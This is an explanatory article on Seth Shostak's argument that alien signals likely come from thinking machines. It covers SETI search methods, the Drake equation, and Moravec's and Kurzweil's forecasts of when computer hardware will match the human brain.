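# Seth Shostak's argument that societies with radio build thinking machines within a few centuries

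## Who is Seth Shostak, and why does SETI care what aliens are made of?

Seth Shostak (born 1943) is an American radio astronomer and the senior astronomer of the SETI Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California. Astronomers in SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, look for radio or laser signals that nature could not have produced, since such a signal would show that someone elsewhere has technology. Shostak has argued since at least 2009 that the sender of such a signal would probably be a machine.

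Shostak argues that our telescopes can detect a society once it invents radio, and that it builds thinking machines within a few centuries of doing so. If those machines last much longer than the biological phase did, most of the societies transmitting at any moment are machine societies. He told BBC News, in remarks reprinted by Marketplace (2010), that thinking machines follow radio "within a few hundred years", "at least if we're any example". In an undated essay for Caltech alumni, he puts the interval for humanity at two centuries or less.

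### Shostak and the SETI Institute

Shostak has a physics degree from Princeton and a doctorate in astronomy from Caltech. According to his biography at Edge, a website for essays by scientists, he spent much of his career studying galaxies with radio telescopes and published about sixty papers in professional journals and more than four hundred popular articles. He joined the SETI Institute in 1991, chaired the SETI study group of the International Academy of Astronautics for a decade, and is still an author on observing papers. He therefore writes about the search as an insider, but on computing he relies on other people's forecasts. He acknowledges this by crediting the prediction of machine successors to "the artificial-intelligence community".

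The SETI Institute opened in 1984 with, by its own account, a single project, NASA's SETI programme, and two employees: Tom Pierson, a former university grants administrator, and the astronomer Jill Tarter. Congress ended NASA's survey in 1993, and private donors have funded most of the American search since. The SETI Institute (2024) now reports having more than 100 scientists, who work on subjects from planetary science to the origins of life. In the Caltech essay, Shostak estimates that only about a dozen people worldwide search for signals full time.

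### How a radio search works

Radio has dominated SETI from the start. *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (Sheikh, Hort and colleagues, 2026), which Shostak co-authored, gives the reasons. Radio waves cross the Galaxy at the speed of light, gas and dust do not dim them, and the natural radio sky is fairly quiet. People have used radio for about a century, so searching for it requires no guesses about unknown technology. The astronomer Frank Drake made the first search in 1960, pointing a 26-metre dish in West Virginia at two nearby Sun-like stars and scanning 4,000 channels. Nobody has confirmed a signal since.

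SETI astronomers look for a narrowband signal, one whose power sits in a very narrow range of radio frequencies, rather than the prime numbers or digits of pi that films tend to show. *When Will We Find the Extraterrestrials?* (Shostak, 2009) explains that a receiver collects more noise when it takes in a wider band. If a signal delivers power P to the telescope and each hertz of bandwidth adds noise n, a channel B hertz wide that holds the whole signal has a signal-to-noise ratio of P/(nB). A television signal is about 5 million hertz wide, so concentrating the same power into one hertz would raise the ratio about five million times. In a 2016 article for the magazine Nautilus, Shostak compared this to a laser pointer, which looks bright on a few thousandths of a watt because all its light falls in a narrow range of wavelengths.

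A one-hertz channel can carry almost no message. SETI researchers accept this because their first aim is only to learn that someone is transmitting, and they could look for the content later with a bigger telescope. Narrowness is also the best available sign that a signal is artificial. Quasars and pulsars emit across a wide range of frequencies, and even masers, the gas clouds that produce the narrowest natural radio lines, emit far broader signals than human transmitters do.

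Human transmitters are therefore the main nuisance, and most of the work goes into ruling them out. One test is whether the signal's frequency drifts. A transmitter on the ground turns with the Earth, as the telescope does, so its frequency holds steady. A transmitter on another world moves relative to the telescope at a changing speed, so the Doppler effect makes its frequency drift slowly up or down. Another test uses position, because a real signal should come from one point among the stars and fade when the telescope points slightly away from it.

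The largest survey so far with the Allen Telescope Array, 42 six-metre dishes that the SETI Institute operates in northern California, applies both tests. *A Technosignature Survey Of The Anti-Solar Point* (Gerrard and Sheikh, 2026) reports that software picked out almost 169 million narrowband, drifting hits in the 84 observing sessions analysed by September 2026. Discarding the frequencies most crowded with human transmissions left about 75 million, and comparing a beam on the target with a beam beside it left 27 million. The software plotted the most promising 11,000 or so for people to inspect. Of the 8,473 plots that the team had sorted into types, 25 showed a drifting signal that stood out only in the beam on the target, and the team has scheduled another look at the ten sky positions they came from.

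Experience suggests that interference will explain candidate signals. *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (MacMahon and Czech, 2026) reviews a private programme that began in 2015 with a commitment of $100 million over ten years. Its best-known candidate came from a telescope pointed at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, and passed every filter the team then had. The team later found similar signals in data from other parts of the sky and concluded that the source was human.

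### Where the telescopes point

An astronomer looking for aliens can sweep as much of the sky as possible or observe chosen stars one by one. A sweep requires no theory about where aliens live, but, as Shostak observed in Nautilus, most of the observing time goes to empty space. If aliens live on planets or moons, observing nearby stars is a better use of the telescope.

The list is usually based on biology. Astronomers call a planet habitable when its distance from its star would allow liquid water on the surface; the range of suitable distances is the star's habitable zone. In 2016 the Institute was searching 20,000 red dwarfs, which are small, dim, common stars. Perhaps half of them have a rocky planet in the habitable zone, and most are billions of years old. Life on Earth took billions of years to evolve from microbes to a technological species.

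The current survey with the Allen array rests on the same idea, though less obviously. Its astronomers watch the point in the sky directly opposite the Sun, because anyone there would see the Earth cross the Sun's face, could work out that it lies in the habitable zone, and might choose that moment to send a signal. Gerrard and Sheikh acknowledge that habitability is usually defined by assuming that life needs water. They defend this as practical, since life as we know it is the only kind anyone has studied.

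### Radio as a test of intelligence

SETI's working definition of intelligence, in Shostak's words, is "can you build a radio transmitter?" By this standard, dolphins are not intelligent, and neither was any human before the end of the nineteenth century, even those who wrote great literature. The definition is useful because it picks out exactly the societies that a radio telescope could find. It does not specify what the builders are made of, so a machine that transmits qualifies just as an animal does.

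This is why Shostak counts from a society's first use of radio. SETI cannot detect a species before then, so the time it spends on stone tools or agriculture doesn't affect what a search will find. The search is affected by how long the society stays biological once it can transmit. Shostak's whole argument therefore depends on the radio-to-AI interval, the time from a society's first use of radio to its first thinking machine. On Earth he starts this interval at about 1900, a date he gave in Popular Science's *Our first contact with aliens might be with their robots*.

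A society becomes detectable some time after it invents radio, since Marconi's equipment would not have been detectable from another star. In his explanation of the Drake equation for the SETI Institute's website, Shostak says that by 2021 humanity had been transmitting widely, at powers someone in another solar system might conceivably pick up, for less than a century. If so, the detectable part of a society's biological phase is somewhat shorter than the radio-to-AI interval, which helps his case.

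### The Drake equation and L

How many societies are on the air at once is a separate matter, and SETI researchers usually approach it through a formula that Drake wrote in 1961 as the agenda for a meeting:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

N is the number of societies in the Galaxy whose signals we could detect now. R* is the number of suitable stars that form each year, fp the fraction of those stars with planets, and ne the average number of planets per system that could support life. Of the planets that could support life, fl is the fraction on which life appears, fi the fraction of planets with life that produce intelligence, and fc the fraction of intelligent species that develop detectable technology. L is the average number of years such a society stays detectable.

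The SETI Institute's *Drake Equation*, a page Shostak last updated in 2021, explains the equation's logic by comparing it to a university. A college that admits 1,000 students a year and keeps each for four years has about 4,000 students. Similarly, the number of transmitting societies, N, is the number that appear each year, found by multiplying the first six factors, times L, the number of years each keeps transmitting. The people at the 1961 meeting guessed that about one such society appears each year in the whole Galaxy. On that guess N equals L, so Drake's preferred figure of 10,000 years for L gives 10,000 societies.

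Astronomers have since pinned down the share of stars with planets fairly well. They have no comparable estimate of L, because it depends on how aliens behave, and published estimates of N run from one to several million. Even the meaning of L is unsettled. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, ask what a lifetime would be for a civilisation that founds colonies, or whose technology changes so much that it loses the link with its parent civilisation. They define L as the average lifetime of any technosignature, meaning any observable sign of technology. Shostak's machines raise the same difficulty. If a society's machines take over its transmitters, the years they broadcast still count towards L, even after the biology has stopped mattering, and the equation gives the same N whether the broadcasters are biological or machines.

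### The computing terms

The short interval depends on a trend in computing that Shostak loosely calls Moore's law. He generally means the growth in how much computing power a fixed sum, such as $1,000, will buy. Economists and engineers call this measure price-performance. Strictly, Moore's law is an observation by Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals, roughly every two years in its best-known form. Transistor counts and price-performance have tended to rise together, but one can slow down while the other does not.

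Both grow exponentially, so each has a doubling time. A quantity that doubles every T years grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t years. Shostak says the speed of SETI searches doubles every 18 months, which means it grows by a factor of about 100 in ten years and about a million in thirty. Other quantities grow at different rates, as his own computers show. He had one in 1977 that ran at one megahertz, and some thirty years later a laptop that ran at more than a gigahertz. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, therefore grew about a thousandfold, which is ten doublings, or one every three years. That is half the exponential rate of SETI search speed, and over thirty years it produces a thousand times less growth.

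Shostak uses "thinking machine" to mean a machine with human-level general intelligence. He sometimes abbreviates this as GAI, though most people write AGI, for artificial general intelligence. The intelligence must be general, so Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, does not qualify. Shostak says it "didn't think".

Speed alone does not make a computer a thinking machine. In 2009 Shostak expected a desktop computer to match the human brain's computing power by 2020, but he said it would not necessarily be able to think, because that would depend on software. Hardware parity is the point at which an affordable computer matches the brain's estimated processing rate, and it could come well before or well after a thinking machine. Shostak has also bet a cup of coffee that SETI will find a signal within a generation. That forecast depends on faster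 electronics too, but it is about how quickly astronomers can search the stars, so the arrival of thinking machines on Earth would not settle the bet.

### What the aliens' makeup changes

A century ago, many astronomers thought Martians had covered their planet with canals, so the sensible way to find them was to look through a large telescope. Scientists who hope to find life on Mars today expect microbes, so they want to drill. Shostak uses the comparison to show that what we believe about aliens determines where we look for them. He thinks SETI has assumed since its beginnings, without much reflection, that aliens live on a world like ours.

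In *What ET Will Look Like and Why We Should Care*, a paper for an astronautics congress, Shostak (2009) argued that if synthetic intelligence follows soon after communication technology, astronomers who search habitable systems "may be chasing a very short-lived prey". Surface water and a light atmosphere may be good guides to biology, but machines need neither water nor air. They could work in the space between the stars, and Shostak has suggested that energy supplies would matter more to them than climate.

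However, that advice also depends on the machines having moved away from the planet where their makers evolved, which does not follow from the timing argument. A machine society might stay on or near that planet, and then the present target lists of habitable worlds could still include its location.

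## How does Shostak get from radio to thinking machines?

Shostak was writing about machine aliens by 1998. He later argued for them on the grounds that machines travel between the stars more easily than animals do. By 2009 he was making a timing argument, that societies with radio build thinking machines within a few centuries. The timing argument is more ambitious because it applies to any society with radio, while the travel argument requires only a few societies to have built thinking machines.

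### From a possibility to a timescale

In his popular book *Sharing the Universe* (1998), Shostak asked, "But what if E.T. isn't biological?" The futurist Allen Tough quotes the passage in *Post-biological Implications for SETI* (2002). In it, Shostak suggests that astronomers try some unconventional targets, since they are looking for intelligence and not for biology. Tough cites page 201, and Publishers Weekly's review lists the book at 206 pages, so machines seem to have been a late addition to a book about other things. The historian of astronomy Steven Dick, in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003), credits the idea to earlier writers, MacGowan and Ordway in 1966 and the physicist Paul Davies in 1995, and complains that nobody had followed it to its conclusion.

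At first, Shostak was more interested in whether intelligence was likely to evolve at all than in how long it took. In *The Shape of things to Come*, a column from about the same period, he mentioned that life on Earth took nearly four billion years to produce humans, but added that "the time scale is less important than the probability".

He went further in Siduri's *Interview with Seth Shostak* (2001), published on the informal website Pigdog. He said that most of the intelligence in the Galaxy might be artificial, because distance and danger hardly matter to a machine. A ship needs an enormous amount of energy to reach the nearest star within fifty years, but a machine could take ten thousand years to get there. Even if only one in ten million worlds with life produced an intelligent species, the machines built by those few species could spread and become the majority.

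In *Living Machines*, a short undated text, Shostak estimates that machines travelling at 1% of the speed of light could spread through the Galaxy within a few tens of millions of years. In his account, biological societies settle other worlds first, which protects them from extinction and gives them time to engineer machines. This argument doesn't require the machines to come soon after radio, because a society that took 100,000 years to build one could still fill the Galaxy with its descendants.

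By the spring of 2009, Shostak was basing his argument on the short gap between radio and thinking machines. "My point is that this is a timescale argument," he told an audience at Caltech. He then took the argument to an astronautics congress in Daejeon, South Korea. IAA SETI's programme for the *38th Symposium on the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2009) lists his talk for 14 October. In the abstract, he wrote that synthetic intelligence arrives "shortly after" communication technology, but he gave no figure.

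The journal version of Shostak's argument appeared online in *Acta Astronautica* on 7 July 2010 (Edwards, 2010, *SETI may be looking in the wrong places*), and by then he was giving a timescale. Astrobio.net's *ET machines sought by astronomer* quotes him as saying that a society able to contact the cosmos is "at most only a few hundred years away" from going over to artificial intelligence. "At most" makes this an upper limit, which is harder to defend than a rough estimate when there is only one example, humanity.

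In two later congress abstracts, Shostak uses the timing argument to advise searchers. In *Seeking Intelligence Far Beyond Our Own*, Shostak (2011) wrote that a search has little chance of detecting a signal if technological societies last less than 10,000 years. A realistic search should therefore assume that the societies it seeks last longer than that and are well ahead of us. It should also assume that they are post-biological, since machines arrive early in a society's technological life. This argument shows only that a search for anything else would probably fail, not that long-lived societies exist. Shostak (2012) resubmitted the abstract under the same title the next year, but lowered the threshold to 1,000 years. That makes the advice depend more on a short interval between radio and AI, because 1,000 years is only about three times "a few centuries".

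### The six steps of "Thinking Outside the SETI Box"

Shostak's most orderly statement of the argument came out of a three-day symposium that the John Templeton Foundation sponsored near London in September 2015. In *Thinking Outside the SETI Box*, his contribution to the SETI Institute's *The True Nature of Aliens*, he mentions that Google's AlphaGo had beaten an expert at Go. Google announced that result in January 2016, so he finished the essay some months after the meeting.

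He declines at the outset to review AI research. He assumes that machines with general intelligence, his GAI, will appear "if not in this century, then in the next", and calls the timing "of little consequence" for SETI. What follows, he thinks, is straightforward:

1. If our own example is typical, GAI follows radio within a few centuries.
2. There is no reason to believe that upgrades to biological brains can keep pace with it.
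3. Artificial intelligence can evolve quickly, by its own design, so it soon exceeds biological intelligence.
4. It repairs itself, and so has an indefinite lifetime.
5. GAI is the dominant intelligence in any society even slightly past the point of being able to signal into space.
6. Engineers design GAI from the top down, whereas evolution built biology from the bottom up. We cannot forecast its talents or interests, but we can assume that it survives.

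Shostak may mean that the exact date of thinking machines is unimportant so long as it falls within a few centuries of radio. That would reconcile his calling timing unimportant with his opening claim about timing. "The next" century ends in 2200, about 300 years after radio arrived on Earth.

The claim that GAI dominates is drawn from the steps before it. If thinking machines arrive soon after radio and improve quickly, and brains cannot keep up, the most intelligent thing in the society will soon be a machine. That machine would not necessarily be in charge, though, and a SETI astronomer cares about who or what runs the transmitters. Shostak had supplied a reason in 2001, when he told Siduri that people would let a very smart machine run some part of the world because "if you don't do it, maybe the next guy does it". The argument needs this competitive pressure to explain why machines would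 take charge, but the six steps leave it out.

Shostak defends the assumption about survival differently from the rest. He concedes that it sounds Darwinian, but argues that without it we could not hope to find GAI today, so late in the life of the universe. A search would not find machines that switched themselves off long ago, but that is no reason to think that most machines last.

From these steps he concludes that if this path is common, most of the intelligence in the universe is non-biological.

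### The premises and where they come from

The six steps say little about how a society gets from radio to GAI in the first place. Shostak fills that in elsewhere, mostly in the Caltech lecture and in interviews. Put together, the timing argument runs as follows:

1. A society becomes detectable through radio.
2. Computers follow radio within decades.
3. Computing power then grows exponentially.
4. Thinking machines follow, within a few centuries of radio.
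5. Thinking machines improve themselves far faster than biology evolves.
6. Other technological societies develop in the same way.

Therefore a society is biological for only a few centuries after it becomes detectable, and machines are its dominant intelligence from then on.

Radio makes a society detectable almost by definition, since SETI searches mainly for radio signals. Shostak supports the next step, from radio to computers, with dates from human history. "By 1900 you had radio; by 1945 you had computers," he told Popular Science, adding that this seemed to him "a hard arc to avoid". He offered no mechanism, but there is a plausible one. The first electronic computers ran on vacuum tubes, which engineers had developed largely for radio, so a society with good radios already has many of the parts for a computer.

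Shostak takes the idea of exponential growth in computing from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, whose price-performance graph appears in the Caltech article. In his essay for the SETI Institute, Shostak also credits Moravec with forecasting that everyday computers would match the brain's processing power in less than ten years. Dick reports that Moravec had gone further in 1988, when he expected machines to become "as complex as ourselves" within the next century and then to replace us.

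The step from fast computers to thinking ones matters most, and Shostak's support for it is mixed. He argues that thinking machines are possible. In a 2001 interview, he told Siduri that the brain looks like a slow computer running in salt water, and that unless there is something magical about it, some algorithm could do what it does. Dick says the general view that machines can equal human intelligence is quite contentious. Even if it is right, it doesn't establish how long people would take to find the algorithm. Shostak joked in the same interview that AI researchers always see success around the corner, and that there are a lot of corners.

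He still relies on those researchers for the timing. In the symposium essay, he writes that machines will equal us by mid-century "if researchers in the field of artificial intelligence (AI) are to be believed". He also repeats AI entrepreneur Peter Voss's observation that engineers at the time could build a machine that was excellent at one narrow task or mediocre at many, with nothing in between. So he accepted the forecasts even though he knew how far chess and Go programs were from general intelligence.

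Shostak cites the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil on machine self-improvement. Both predicted a "singularity", which Shostak describes as the time when our devices' intellectual capacities swamp our own. He took the conclusion from them but makes his own argument for it by comparing evolution with engineering.

Shostak assumes that other societies follow the same path, and he usually flags this with an "if". He told The Daily Beast that if we picture aliens as our own future, "then the aliens are machines". This works well against colleagues who already picture aliens as more advanced versions of us, because it extends their own assumption, but anyone who doesn't share that assumption can ignore it. Futurism quotes him making a more modest claim, that if we can build such machines, "some extraterrestrials will have already done it". That is easy to accept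 if the Galaxy has enough societies, but "some" is much less than the "majority" he needs. The philosopher Susan Schneider's short window observation restates the premise and cites Shostak for it, so it isn't independent support.

### Evolution and design

Darwinian evolution is slow because nothing steers it. Mutations happen at random, and most of those that affect survival or reproduction are harmful. A useful mutation spreads only as its carriers leave more offspring over many generations, and many offspring have to die or fail to reproduce for a species to adapt. The chemist Steven Benner, writing in the same SETI Institute collection, stresses that mutations occur without regard to what an organism needs now or will need later.

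A designer can do both. In Shostak's example, a machine adds memory by building the circuits and plugging them in. He calls this Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. Machines could also pass on what they have learned, so that, in Astrobio.net's summary of his view, each new machine starts with all of its predecessor's knowledge, while a human child starts from nothing.

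Shostak said computers improve so much faster than animals evolve that "it just blows Darwin away," and his favourite illustration is the horse. He told the Caltech audience that horses were knee-high sixty million years ago and that natural selection has since brought them to their present size. His own computers became a thousand times faster in about thirty years.

In the same lecture, Shostak gives figures for brain weight, which is a better comparison with clock speed than height is. Our ancestors had one-pound brains three million years ago, two-pound brains one million years ago, and three-pound brains today. Tripling in three million years is equivalent to doubling every 1.9 million years. Shostak's computers doubled in speed every three years or so, about 600,000 times as often. Neither brain weight nor clock speed measures intelligence, so the exact ratio means little. But the gap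 would remain very large after almost any correction, which is enough to show that natural selection won't noticeably change a species in the few centuries after it invents radio.

Shostak adds that brains have nearly stopped growing. Ours makes up less than 2% of our body weight but uses about 25 watts, a quarter of our calories. Babies' heads are already large enough to make birth difficult, and he joked that a person with a ten-pound brain would twist their head off the first time they turned it. These limits come from human anatomy, so an alien that laid eggs or had a thicker neck would face different ones. And if evolution is hundreds of thousands of times too slow, it makes no difference whether brains could keep growing.

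The serious rival to the machine is a deliberately improved biological brain. Benner thought in 2015 that people were perhaps a scientific generation away from editing the genes they pass to their children. A species that can do this no longer depends on natural selection to change, but it is still biological. Shostak's contrast between slow evolution and fast design does not apply here, because both the brain and the machine would be designed.

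Shostak again uses a horse to argue that brain implants would be a temporary step. He said at Caltech that putting chips in our brains is like putting a four-cylinder engine in a horse, and that after a while you get rid of the horse and build a Maserati. When he used an earlier version of the comparison in a 2001 interview, with six cylinders and a Ferrari, Siduri objected that in this case the horse is building the engine. The objection is a good one because people upgrading themselves, unlike an engineer who only wants speed, have an obvious reason to keep the original. Shostak replied that hybrid technologies never last long, and another person at the interview pointed out that a successful hybrid stops being called one.

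Dick gives hybrids a larger role than Shostak does. He expects societies between 100 and 1,000 years into their technological life to be a mixture of machines and biology, and to become fully post-biological only after that. On his schedule, a society would still be part biological at the end of Shostak's "few hundred years".

Another weakness of the computer example is that human engineers designed every generation of Shostak's laptop. The thousandfold gain shows that design is faster than natural selection, but leaves open whether machines can take over the designing. Smithsonian Magazine, reporting one of his talks, mentions scientists who think machines can become only as smart as their designers. That cannot be right for narrow tasks, since chess programs already beat the people who wrote them, but Shostak's argument depends on machines also surpassing their designers at designing minds.

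If it is wrong there, progress could speed up sharply. At Caltech he expected desktop computers to take twenty years to go from the processing power of one human brain to that of all humanity. A year later Astrobio.net quoted him as saying that a machine with one person's intellect would have a successor "more intelligent than all humanity combined" within five years. He may not have changed his mind, since the later figure is about intelligence rather than processing power, but the five-year figure makes sense only if the machines help to build their successors.

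### A strong version and a weak one

Shostak makes the timing claim in two strengths, often in the same conversation.

The strong version of Shostak's argument uses the computing trend to predict when a thinking machine will arrive, which makes it precise enough to be proved wrong. Extending the trend gives a year when hardware will match the brain, which Shostak put at 2020 when he spoke at Caltech. A thinking machine might follow at once "if the software guys can keep up". The prediction requires that the trend continues, that the estimate of the brain's computing power is roughly right, and that programmers don't fall far behind.

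The weak version of the argument doesn't depend on a specific date. Right after giving 2020, Shostak said "or 2050 or 2100, it doesn't matter". He gave his fullest explanation to the journalist Jennifer Abbasi in *SETI's Seth Shostak on How, When, and Where We Will Meet Aliens*, telling her that a machine as smart as we are might come 10, 50, 100 or even 200 years after hardware parity. Either way, he said, "you invent radio and then, within a few centuries, you've invented machine intelligence". A 200-year delay from 2020 would put machine intelligence in 2220, 320 years after radio.

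SETI needs only the weak version, because the societies it might detect could be millions of years old, and on that scale the difference between building a thinking machine in 2040 and in 2220 is negligible. Most technical objections also leave the weak version intact. If Moravec had underestimated the brain's computing power by a factor of a thousand, parity would come only fifteen years late, assuming computing power doubles every 18 months, the rate Shostak gave Abbasi. Even if chips stopped improving for fifty years, there would still be time to spare.

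However, the weak version is less well supported than it seems. Moravec's graph can support a date for hardware parity, but it cannot show that the software will arrive within 200 years of that date. Once Shostak allows a delay that long, the timing of the thinking machine depends on the software. For the software, he has the forecasts of AI researchers and the argument that brains are not magical. He told Abbasi that he does not believe people who say we will never build such a machine. But a sceptic could agree that the brain is a kind of computer and still expect people to need a thousand years to match it, and the "not magical" argument gives no reason to expect 200 instead.

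A thousand years would make little difference to Dick's argument. He estimated that a society becomes post-biological a few hundred or a few thousand years into its technological life, and still concluded that biological societies are a tiny minority, because he allowed civilisations to last up to billions of years. The broader conclusion would therefore hold even if the change took longer than Shostak's "few centuries", provided the machines last long enough.

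The weak version is also very hard to test by waiting. Building a thinking machine would confirm it for Earth, but its latest date is 2220, so a failure to build one could not refute it for almost two centuries.

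## How does a computing trend yield a date for machine intelligence?

Shostak told his Caltech audience that a desktop computer would match the human brain by 2020, a date he read off a graph by Moravec. Moravec and Kurzweil both forecast by plotting how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy in each past year and extending the trend. They then estimated how many calculations per second a human brain performs. The year in which the trend reaches that estimate is the forecast date of hardware parity. This date is for hardware only, and both men made separate arguments about software.

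### Moravec's graph

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, plotted 150 machines from 1900 to 1997, starting with mechanical calculators. He measured their speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions (basic steps such as adding two numbers) per second. The vertical axis is logarithmic, and each major division marks a thousandfold increase, so growth with a constant doubling time would form a straight line. Moravec's points curve upwards because the doubling time was getting shorter.

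By his account, computing power per dollar doubled every four years between 1900 and 1940, a thousandfold increase, and every two years between 1940 and 1980, a millionfold increase. The doubling time fell to 18 months in the 1980s and to about 12 months in the late 1990s.

The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2002) estimated in *The Progress of Computing* that computer performance, adjusted for cost, had improved by a factor of between 1 and 5 trillion since 1900. Moravec's rates multiply out to about 13 trillion by 1997, which is fairly close for a graph that covers thirteen powers of ten. They disagree about the early years. Nordhaus found perhaps a tenfold gain in the whole century before the Second World War, while Moravec has a thousandfold gain in the last forty years of that period. This does not affect the date of parity, which depends only on how fast the trend rises from the present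 onwards.

Moravec knew that engineers kept predicting the end of this growth. In the mid-1970s, the finest details on a chip were approaching 3 micrometres, barely larger than the wavelength of the light that printed them, and experienced engineers wrote many articles warning that the limit was near. Progress sped up instead, and when similar warnings appeared in 1996, Moravec expected them to be wrong too. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, accepted that Moore's law would end by 2019, but he thought another technology would take over, as transistors had taken over from vacuum tubes.

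This record is a good reason to distrust any particular announcement that growth is about to stop. But the method depends on the doubling time staying the same for another twenty or thirty years, which the record supports much less strongly.

### How much computing does a brain do?

A brain doesn't run instructions that can be counted, so Moravec looked for a piece of nervous tissue whose job a computer program could already do. He could then count the instructions the program used and scale up to the whole brain.

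He chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres leave it, and each one reports edges or movement in its own small patch of the image. The retina seems to process about ten images per second, so it makes about 10 million of these detections per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection. Doing the retina's job therefore takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives

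1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS = 10^14 instructions per second.

The weakest step is the last one, because it assumes that every cubic centimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina. Moravec gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000. Scaling by neurons instead of volume would therefore give 10^12 instructions per second, a hundredth of the estimate by volume. One argument for using volume is that much of the brain's bulk is wiring between neurons, which presumably does something. But the choice is a judgement, and Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, called the step a "risky extrapolation" that would have to serve until something better came along.

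Moravec supported the estimate with chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second, and an ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions for each, so at chess Deep Blue was equivalent to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS. That is one thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would explain why the two were about equal. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the brain were a hundred times more powerful than Moravec thought, an efficiency of one in three thousand would explain the match just as well.

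Moravec estimated the computing power needed to do the brain's work with efficient programs, which could be much less than the power needed to imitate the brain cell by cell. His total works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. He conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses per second.

Kurzweil counted the activity of the parts instead. He took 100 billion neurons, gave each an average of 1,000 connections, and assumed that each connection performs 200 calculations per second:

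10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

This estimate is 200 times Moravec's. Kurzweil called it conservatively high, and it probably is if many connections do redundant work, because a good program could skip that work.

Two decades later, Joseph Carlsmith surveyed the question for the funder Open Philanthropy, consulting more than 30 experts. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) measured computing in FLOP/s, or floating point operations per second. These operations are additions, multiplications and similar steps on numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. They aren't identical to Moravec's instructions or Kurzweil's calculations, but the difference is small compared with the disagreements about the brain.

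Carlsmith compared several methods. One adds up the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance, which is close to Kurzweil's approach. Another, like Moravec's, scales up an estimate for one part of the brain. A third calculates an upper limit from the brain's energy supply and Landauer's principle, which gives the physical minimum of energy needed to erase a bit of information.

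Carlsmith gave most weight to modelling the brain's mechanisms, and found estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and put the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 at under 10%. He trusted scaling from the retina less, because it is uncertain how much computing would fully replicate a retina and because the rest of the brain may work differently. Some recent models of retinal neurons imply higher estimates than Moravec's, though Carlsmith considered them weak evidence.

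Moravec's 10^14 and Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 both fall inside Carlsmith's plausible range. This supports them only mildly, because estimates within that range can differ by a factor of 10,000. Carlsmith also points out that it is easier to show that an amount of computing is enough than that it is necessary. A computer might match the brain with far less computing than any of these figures, in which case parity would come earlier.

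### From an estimate to a year

Suppose $1,000 buys P calculations per second today, and that this amount doubles every T years. After t years it buys P × 2^(t/T). If the brain performs B calculations per second, parity comes when the two are equal, and solving for t gives

years to parity = T × log2(B/P).

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to go, and T is how long each one takes.

Moravec put the computing power available to individual AI programs at 500 MIPS in 1998. His estimate for the human brain, 100 million MIPS, is 200,000 times as much, or 17.6 doublings. If computing power doubles every 12 months, it reaches that level after 17.6 years, in 2016. Doubling every 18 months takes 26 years, until 2024, and doubling every 24 months takes 35 years, until 2033.

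The starting figure is uncertain too. Moravec (1998) says in *Power and Presence*, a chapter of his book *Robot*, that personal computers passed 100 MIPS in 1997. Starting from that point leaves 19.9 doublings, and the three dates become 2017, 2027 and 2037.

Moravec forecast that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS in the 2020s "at the present rate". But he also put that rate at one doubling a year, which gives 2016 or 2017, so he may have been allowing for some slowing down. To get Shostak's date of 2020 from Moravec's numbers, computing power would have to double every 14 or 15 months, somewhat faster than the 18 months Shostak usually quotes.

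The next table starts from 500 MIPS in 1998 and varies the estimate of the brain as well as the doubling time.

| Brain estimate (calculations per second) | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13, low end of Carlsmith's plausible range | 2012 | 2019 | 2027 |
| 10^14, Moravec | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 |
| 10^15, more likely than not enough for Carlsmith | 2019 | 2029 | 2040 |
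| 2 × 10^16, Kurzweil | 2023 | 2036 | 2049 |
| 10^17, high end of Carlsmith's plausible range | 2026 | 2039 | 2053 |
| 10^21, under 10% chance of needing more for Carlsmith | 2039 | 2059 | 2080 |

A large error in the estimate of the brain's computing power changes the predicted date only slightly. Multiplying the estimate by ten adds log2(10), or about 3.3, doublings, which take 3.3 years at 12 months per doubling, 5 years at 18 months and 6.6 years at 24 months. Kurzweil defended his own figure by saying that a change of several orders of magnitude would move his prediction by relatively few years. At 18 months per doubling, Carlsmith's whole plausible range of brain estimates gives dates within a 20-year span, from 2019 to 2039.

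The latest date in the table, 2080, comes from combining a very high estimate of the brain's computing power with the longest of the three doubling times. It is still only 180 years after radio, well within Shostak's "few centuries".

Errors in the doubling time matter more, because they apply to every doubling. With 17.6 doublings to go, each extra month per doubling delays parity by about a year and a half. The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays the same until parity. If growth slows, parity comes later, and if growth stops too early, parity never comes. As one indication of the trend's progress, Carlsmith reports that a chip that performed about 10^14 FLOP/s cost roughly $10,000 in 2020. At that price, $1,000 bought about a tenth of the computing power that Moravec thought would match a brain.

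The predicted date also depends on Moravec's budget of $1,000. The most powerful supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and were already within a factor of a hundred of his estimate of the brain's computing power. He expected supercomputers to pass that estimate within a decade, but he doubted that anyone would use a $20 million machine to do what an ordinary person could do. He thought machines with human abilities would make sense only once they cost less than people, which he took to mean about $1,000 for the "brain".

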